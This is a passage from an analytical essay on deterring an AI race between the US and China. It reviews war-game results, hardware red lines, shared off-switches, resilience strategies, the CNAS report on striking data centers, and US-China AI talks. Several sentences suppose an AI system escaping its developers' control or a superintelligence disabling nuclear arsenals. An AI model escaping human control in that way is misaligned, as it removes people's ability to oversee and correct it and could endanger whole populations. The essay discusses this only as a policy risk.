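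Direct precedents for cyberattacks on data centers are rare. Millennium Post mentions one from 2024, when Ukrainian hackers destroyed data in a data center linked to the Russian military. But the two countries were already at war, so the attack, like the strikes on AWS, shows little about peacetime retaliation.

The evidence on escalation is most reassuring for sabotage that resembles past practice, such as breaking into a company's network and spoiling some of its work, and least reassuring for an attack that causes widespread blackouts or convinces the victim that it is about to lose a decisive race.

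### Tabletop exercises about AI

Tabletop exercises about an AI race can include the high stakes that the historical record lacks. Players take the roles of governments and companies, and a facilitator decides what follows from their choices. In the MIRI essay, Abecassis describes two such exercises, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*. The American and Chinese players commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects in secret. Both projects continued at a slower pace, which Abecassis calls a "stable dynamic".

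This is close to the equilibrium of mutual sabotage in Root's game models. It also counts against the prediction that failed covert sabotage will soon lead to open war, because players often kept sabotaging each other even though they could see that it was not stopping anyone. Abecassis adds that even missile strikes have not halted AI development in any game he has seen. He acknowledges that his sample is limited and does not say how many games it includes.

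A larger set of games is less reassuring. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions of the game *Intelligence Rising*, played between September 2020 and July 2024. The game usually has four teams, two playing the American and Chinese governments and two playing technology companies. Each turn, the teams choose how to use their researchers and take up to two other actions, which they can keep secret. They are racing toward "radically transformative AI", which in the game means AGI or a collection of AI services with comparable effects.

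Most of a typical session resembled the pattern Abecassis describes. Teams used cyberattacks widely, mainly for spying, and the theft of models or research secrets was one of the most common events across the games. Military force usually played little part until near the end, and earlier uses were mostly over Taiwan and its chip factories. Cutting off the supply of chips slowed AI development and made the world less stable, but did not stop the race.

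Near the end of "quite a few games", however, the side that was behind attacked the leader to keep it from finishing. The facilitators call this pattern "bad losers". Some attacks were cyber operations, and others used military force. In a few games, players used nuclear weapons. The games left the facilitators much more worried that an AI race could lead to direct military conflict.

The two accounts are compatible if covert sabotage is stable only while nobody is close to winning. Players tolerate being steadily slowed for years, then abandon restraint when the leader seems about to finish. Iran's opponents behaved somewhat similarly, although they had other reasons for attacking when they did. If so, a long quiet period would be weak evidence that the final months of a race would also be quiet.

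The games also bear on Khoja's point that theft narrows the gap between the two sides. In *Intelligence Rising*, one side often led in AI while the other led in cyber power, and the side behind in AI could suddenly catch up by stealing from the leader. When this happened in the final turn, it sometimes led to negotiations or further attacks. In other cases nobody responded in time, and both sides, now closer together, rushed ahead and built the most advanced AI.

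Gruetzemacher and colleagues also found that building up cyber power could be more destabilizing than building up military power, which the research on real cyberattacks would not suggest. Players minded individual cyberattacks less than military ones, but teams could build up their cyber forces in secret, so rivals could not see how strong those forces had become until someone used them.

#### How much the games can prove

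The same three people helped design *Intelligence Rising*, ran the sessions and wrote the paper. They also decided the results of many player actions, sometimes with dice, so the outcomes partly reflect what they think would happen. They had filled in a standard record for only 17 of the 43 games and relied more on memory and other notes for the rest. They do not say how many games ended with an attack on the leader, so it is unclear how many "quite a few" means.

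Most players knew more about AI than the general public, and many worked on its risks or were training to do so. Five of the sessions took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members often worry about catastrophic risks from AI. Such players may be quicker than real officials to believe that a rival's breakthrough would be decisive, and the research on preventive attack suggests that this belief makes an attack more likely.

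The rules may also encourage fighting at the end, because a team on its last turn can attack without facing retaliation on the next. Cooperation in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma is likewise hardest to sustain in the last round. Real leaders would have to live with the consequences of an attack, unless they thought losing the race would be as final as the end of the game.

*Intelligence Rising* also can't measure how long the covert stage would last, because each turn represents about two years and a recursion might last only months. A saboteur with six months to try three covert attacks before deciding on open force would have to do all this within a quarter of a turn. The game can show that players tend to attack near the finish, but not how many covert methods they would have tried first.

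A game designed as an experiment could answer some of these questions. War on the Rocks describes one called *Tantalus*, which combines cyber, conventional and nuclear operations to study how well deterrence works in cyberspace. Its designers want many people to play under controlled conditions, so that they can compare results statistically instead of relying on a facilitator's impressions. A useful version for MAIM would give some players two months before a rival finished and others two years, and researchers would then count how many in each group skipped covert sabotage.

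## Proposed alternatives to starting with hidden sabotage

In some of the AI war games, players tolerated hidden sabotage for most of the race, then attacked openly when the leader was about to finish. Several authors have proposed other ways to keep a race from ending in open attack. A good alternative would signal more clearly than hidden sabotage, rely on things outsiders can check, and make open conflict less likely.

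### Drawing the red line earlier

MIRI's David Abecassis would set the red line at hardware instead of AI research. States would watch for advanced chip factories or large concentrations of computing power and act before anyone had trained a dangerous model. Abecassis wants deterrence to prevent advanced AI altogether, whereas MAIM would allow AI development until just short of an intelligence recursion.

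This would make the line much easier to see. A satellite can photograph a huge building with its own power supply, and a government that received a warning about one would know which building its rival meant. It would also give the rival more time. With two years instead of six months, the saboteur in the earlier example would have only about a 1% chance of failing throughout, if its methods kept working.

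It might be harder to persuade leaders to enforce such a line, because they would have to threaten a factory that was making chips for ordinary customers and was years away from contributing to a superintelligence. Many of the most advanced chips come from Taiwan, where an attack could start the war that deterrence is meant to prevent.

A fixed limit would also become less useful as algorithms improved. If the computing power needed for a dangerous system halved every year, a limit that was just strict enough today would be eight times too high in three years. Governments would have to keep lowering it, and might have to close data centers that were legal when companies built them.

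The two countries would probably disagree about the starting level too. In the earlier hypothetical, China's largest data center has 7% of the computing power of the largest American one. A limit at half the American site's size would force the United States to cut back, while the Chinese site could grow about sevenfold before reaching it. A limit at the full American size would preserve the American lead.

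Abecassis accepts that an early line would delay some other benefits of advanced AI. A limit on chips that prevents a recursion would also hold back medical research, and a narrower limit might not be possible because AI abilities tend to improve together. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends mostly on how likely someone thinks advanced AI is to cause a catastrophe. Abecassis suggests studying whether states could combine threats with inducements, such as a promise to share the benefits of AI.

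The MAIM proposal uses its own hardware controls for a different purpose. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* describes the paper's focus as keeping chips from terrorists, and treats keeping them from powerful states as a separate aim that is "worth considering".

### Keeping cyberattacks effective

Another option is to make the lower rungs of the escalation ladder more effective, so that no state needs to use missiles. For this reason, Delaney advises MAIM's supporters not to pursue the highest level of cybersecurity. He also suggests making China more aware of the risks of racing, and preparing war plans so that leaders who suddenly decide to stop a rival have better options.

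In a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's essay, Khoja describes a broader version. AI development might need less computing power in the future, or spread across many sites, and either change would make it harder to sabotage. States that valued their mutual vulnerability could agree to centralize their computing anyway, and to disclose how much they had, where it was and what they were using it for.

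Weak defenses would let in other attackers too. Suppose security that China could defeat also gave each of eight less capable groups, such as smaller governments and criminal gangs, an independent 10% chance of stealing the model. The chance that at least one would succeed is 57%. A thief could then sell or publish the model, which would undermine the nonproliferation that *Superintelligence Strategy* also calls for. Delaney also points out that Russia may have more reason than China to attack American projects, since it cannot otherwise compete in AI.

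A developer might reduce this risk by guarding its model weights closely while leaving its power and cooling easier to disrupt. Thieves would get less, and a rival could still shut down the data center. But the developer would notice the shutdown immediately, so this approach would mostly replace covert sabotage with overt cyberattacks.

Starting with an open cyberattack may be an improvement on hidden sabotage, since it is a clearer signal and its effect is easier to check. Leaving networks weak helps rivals see how far a project has advanced, but it does not clarify what the attacker wants. In both cases, the main protection against open war is that the attacker has a milder option than a missile strike and expects it to work.

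### Inspections and shared off-switches

Hendrycks and colleagues would like inspections to replace much of the spying and sabotage that states would rely on at first. States could also agree in advance on how to stop a project that broke agreed limits.

*AGI governance through multi sovereign deterrence* proposes an international body that could restrict access to the computing power and models it controls. States would have their own graduated ways to halt dangerous activity, from collective off-switches to one state intervening alone in extreme cases. The proposal divides these powers to guard against tyranny by the body or anyone else.

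How well a shared switch worked would depend on how many states had to agree to use it. Suppose five states share one. Each has a 70% chance of recognizing a real danger and a 5% chance each year of demanding a stop by mistake:

| Rule for stopping a project | Chance of stopping a real danger | Chance of a mistaken stop in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Any one state can stop it | 99.8% | 23% |
| Three of the five must agree | 84% | 0.1% |
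| Three must agree, and the developer's own government always refuses | 65% | Less than 0.1% |

The table assumes that the states judge independently. In practice they might rely on the same evidence, which would make shared mistakes more common.

If only the United States and China shared the switch, deciding who could use it would be harder. If both governments had to agree, the switch could not stop either of them, because the one that was racing would refuse. If either could use it alone, each could halt the other's AI industry. MAIM already assumes that each country has roughly this power through sabotage, and restarting a data center is easier than rebuilding one, so this second option may be more acceptable than it sounds.

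A government that used the switch would also identify itself and could explain its objection, so nobody would mistake its action for a technical fault. This arrangement would be hard to establish because the leading state would have to accept limits while it was ahead. The switch also would not cover undeclared data centers. Sabotage would therefore remain a fallback, as in the multi-sovereign proposal, though states might need it much less often.

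### Hardening and severe retaliation

Wildeford and Delaney describe a strategy in which the United States rejects MAIM, hardens its AI projects, commits in advance to massive retaliation for any maiming attack, and makes it hard for rivals to judge how advanced its AI is or where to strike. They call this risky, but argue that it preserves the chance of a decisive American victory and "isn't obviously riskier" than MAIM would be without strong coordination on red lines and escalation ladders.

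Part of their case is that MAIM, if it succeeded, would lock in the current balance of power, and the United States would give up a chance to use AI to make the world more liberal and democratic. China's leaders would presumably see the prospect of such a change as a strong reason to attack.

To reduce that danger, Delaney separately advises people who prefer an American race to combine hardening, distributed training and a credible threat of retaliation with efforts to convince China that the United States does not plan to crush it. For example, American developers could write rules that forbid their AI to help overthrow foreign governments and require it to block attempts to build a new AI without this safeguard. Delaney doubts that the United States would accept such strict limits. China would also have to verify that the AI followed the rules, which would be difficult if the project was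 hiding its progress.

The threat of retaliation would be easy to understand, but the state of the American project would, by design, be harder to verify than it is now. Open conflict could become more or less likely, depending on whether China fully or only half believed the threat.

The choice between this strategy and MAIM also depends on which outcomes one considers worst. Delaney compares a nuclear war caused by MAIM, a peaceful slowdown caused by MAIM, and an American race that China does not interrupt. The value of the last two depends on the chance of solving alignment (making AI reliably pursue the goals its developers intend) and on who would shape the future afterwards.

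Suppose an American-led future with aligned AI has a value of 100, a future shared with China 80, a nuclear war 10, and a future with misaligned AI 0. If the chance of solving alignment is 50% in a race and 80% with a slowdown, the race has an expected value of 50 and a peaceful slowdown 64. MAIM is then better than the race if its chance of causing a nuclear war is below about 26%. If a slowdown raises the chance of solving alignment only to 60%, the slowdown's expected value is 48, and the race is better even if MAIM carries no risk of war. Delaney notes that less extreme outcomes are also possible, including a limited war.

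### Mutual restraint and resilience

Mazarr proposes a strategy called Resilient Equilibrium, which is meant to avoid both a race for dominance and a standing threat to attack. The United States and China would formally promise not to preempt each other's AI progress. The United States would also improve its intelligence on AI programs in China and elsewhere, keep investing in AI so that it did not fall decisively behind, and make its AI infrastructure and society more resilient.

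Resilience is the central part. It includes dispersing, concealing and defending data centers, as well as much better cybersecurity, disaster recovery and training for the public. Mazarr expects advanced AI to bring a series of separate dangers, such as an AI system causing harm on its own or someone using one to make a pathogen. Attacks on a rival's data centers would not help with most of these.

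Mazarr also argues that MAIM rests on a misreading of the Cold War. In his account, nuclear peace held because neither side could win by striking first, since the other could always retaliate. MAIM instead makes striking first the normal way to keep order. He would rather give each country enough protected ways to retaliate that an attacker could not expect to go unpunished.

Frelinger and Mueller draw on the same history in their AGI Rideout strategy. In Cold War terms, a country could ride out an attack if enough of its forces survived to respond. Frelinger and Mueller would make the American AI ecosystem more resilient and develop ways to counter a rival's new AI-enabled weapons. Their priority is to avoid strategic disaster whatever course AI takes, and to leave leaders with as many long-term options as possible. They do not aim to win the race or slow it down.

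Both strategies are meant to lower *L*, the loss a state expects if its rival achieves a breakthrough. Suppose a state would lose 100 by striking openly, and the strike had a 50% chance of working. The state would strike if *L* were 1,000 but hold back if resilience reduced *L* to 150.

This may be possible. Delaney notes that a state can isolate its nuclear command systems from outside networks, and that even a superintelligence trying to disable a whole arsenal would probably miss part of it, perhaps dozens of warheads. A state confident that enough warheads would survive would have less to fear from a rival's AI. But nuclear retaliation does not deter an AI that has escaped its developers, so resilience helps a state much less if its main fear is loss of control.

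Mazarr's strategy also has conflicting aims, since each country would try to learn as much as possible about the other's AI while hiding and dispersing its own. From outside, a data center hardened for Resilient Equilibrium looks much like one hardened for a bid for dominance. The difference is the promise not to attack, and Mazarr concedes that the two countries trust each other too little for promises alone to solve the problem.

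Still, this approach relies less than MAIM on verifying exactly what a rival is doing. A state that can withstand an unpleasant surprise doesn't have to detect every intelligence recursion in time, so its leaders can wait for better evidence. How reassuring this is depends on whether superintelligence arrives gradually, as Mazarr expects.

### Planning to intervene openly

Jacob Stokes's *Superpowers and AGI* (CNAS, August 2026) considers what the United States should do if China might reach AGI first. Besides the exercise on when and how to intervene, it recommends tracking the resources going into AGI, setting performance thresholds for frontier systems, holding talks with allies and China, and preparing to "reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first".

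Stokes divides the race into four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is on the cusp, only one has it, and both have it. He warns that the phases might blur together. Wilkins reports that Stokes's discussion of a country that has fallen behind includes sabotage by physical infiltration or cyberattack. According to *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, on the French technology site Developpez.com, Stokes also discusses military strikes on data centers but calls them the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war.

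At an online event on September 3, Stokes said that the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and other bodies should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify extreme measures. He compared this to how earlier policymakers came to understand nuclear weapons, starting with the science and then working out its consequences for policy. He also admitted that for decades American intelligence agencies had not been set up to steal technical secrets, the Chinese news site Guancha reported in *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议袭击中国数据中心* (2026).

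An exercise could be useful even to people who oppose strikes, because it might show officials that they could not identify the right data center or that an attack would achieve too little. It could also speed up decisions. In the earlier example of a 140-day response to a recursion, leaders spent 30 days deciding. If preparation cut that to 10, the response would take 120 days, still too slow for a recursion that takes three months.

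RAND has already run exercises on a related question. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, report that participants' advice depended on how much time they thought the government had, which depended on how they defined AGI. Those who thought AGI would give an advantage to the first country to develop it wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's normal procedures. An exercise of the kind Stokes wants might therefore reveal more about the players' assumptions than about the best time to intervene.

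#### Reactions to the CNAS report

William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project On Government Oversight, a Washington nonprofit, called it extremely reckless to attack Chinese data centers because of what someone might do with them in the future, and warned of a war between two nuclear powers. Stokes himself acknowledged that such strikes could draw the two countries into a full-scale war.

Chinese commentators reacted angrily. Guancha accepted that a think tank's report was not American policy, but argued that openly discussing strikes worsened the atmosphere. Peng Jiahao, a researcher at the Shanghai AI Research Institute, thought such talk showed the United States was getting anxious, according to the Chinese outlet Kankan News's *人工智能专家：妄言攻击中国数据中心因为美国急了* (2026).

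The most detailed response came from Hu Xijin, a former editor-in-chief of the Chinese newspaper *Global Times*, who wrote as a private citizen. In *胡锡进：若美军事打击中国数据中心，应反击其本土目标* (2026), he urged China to treat an attack on its data centers as a declaration of war. He argued that China should hit American bases and data centers in the Asia-Pacific region, as well as targets in the United States. He suggested using an intercontinental missile with a conventional warhead, and wanted China to have more than 1,000 usable nuclear warheads as soon as possible.

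Hu said he wanted to prevent a war by making an attack unthinkable, much as MAIM is meant to prevent a race. But his suggestion carries the risk Delaney warned about, that American officials might mistake such a missile for a nuclear one.

Hu does not speak for the Chinese government, and he noted that officials on neither side discuss such showdowns publicly. His article still shows how a recommendation to hold an exercise can come across in the other country as a proposal to bomb it. Planning for open intervention signals American concern about Chinese AGI much more clearly than hidden sabotage would, but it gives little indication of what would trigger an intervention. If China came to expect strikes, it would have more reason to hide its data centers and prepare strikes of its own.

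Stokes recommends a less alarming option, which is preparing to steal Chinese advances. If the United States were confident that it could copy a Chinese breakthrough quickly, it would have less reason to bomb a data center beforehand. Theft would not help if the Chinese system escaped human control, or if China's lead became decisive before American spies could steal anything.

### Talks between the United States and China

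While think tanks discussed strikes, President Trump and President Xi talked about AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026, and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former American officials thought the talks would also serve American security by giving Washington insight into China's progress and vulnerabilities.

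The Taiwanese outlet i-Media's *美智庫竟把「轟炸中國AI資料中心」列入選項 胡錫進警告：真打就反擊美本土* (2026) reported that the September agenda was to cover the dangers of advanced AI, including AI-enabled cyberattacks. The United States and China discussed AI alongside trade that month, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the talks as candid and constructive.

Xi then made a state visit to the United States. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced afterwards that the two countries would establish a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for AI-related incidents. The next round of the dialogue would be in November. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

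Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States and China should each be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its own models. But EconoTimes reported in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) that by mid-November neither government had publicly said who would staff the warning channel or what would happen after an alert.

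A channel like this could clear up some of the misunderstandings that hidden sabotage creates. A government whose developer had suffered a strange failure could ask about it before retaliating, and a government worried about a recursion could object without damaging anything. The channel wouldn't prove that either side was telling the truth, and it would be a poor substitute for inspections, but it costs very little and doesn't require either country to slow down.

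If both governments took MAIM seriously, they might hesitate to report promptly that one of their models had escaped, because the report would give the rival a reason to attack the project.
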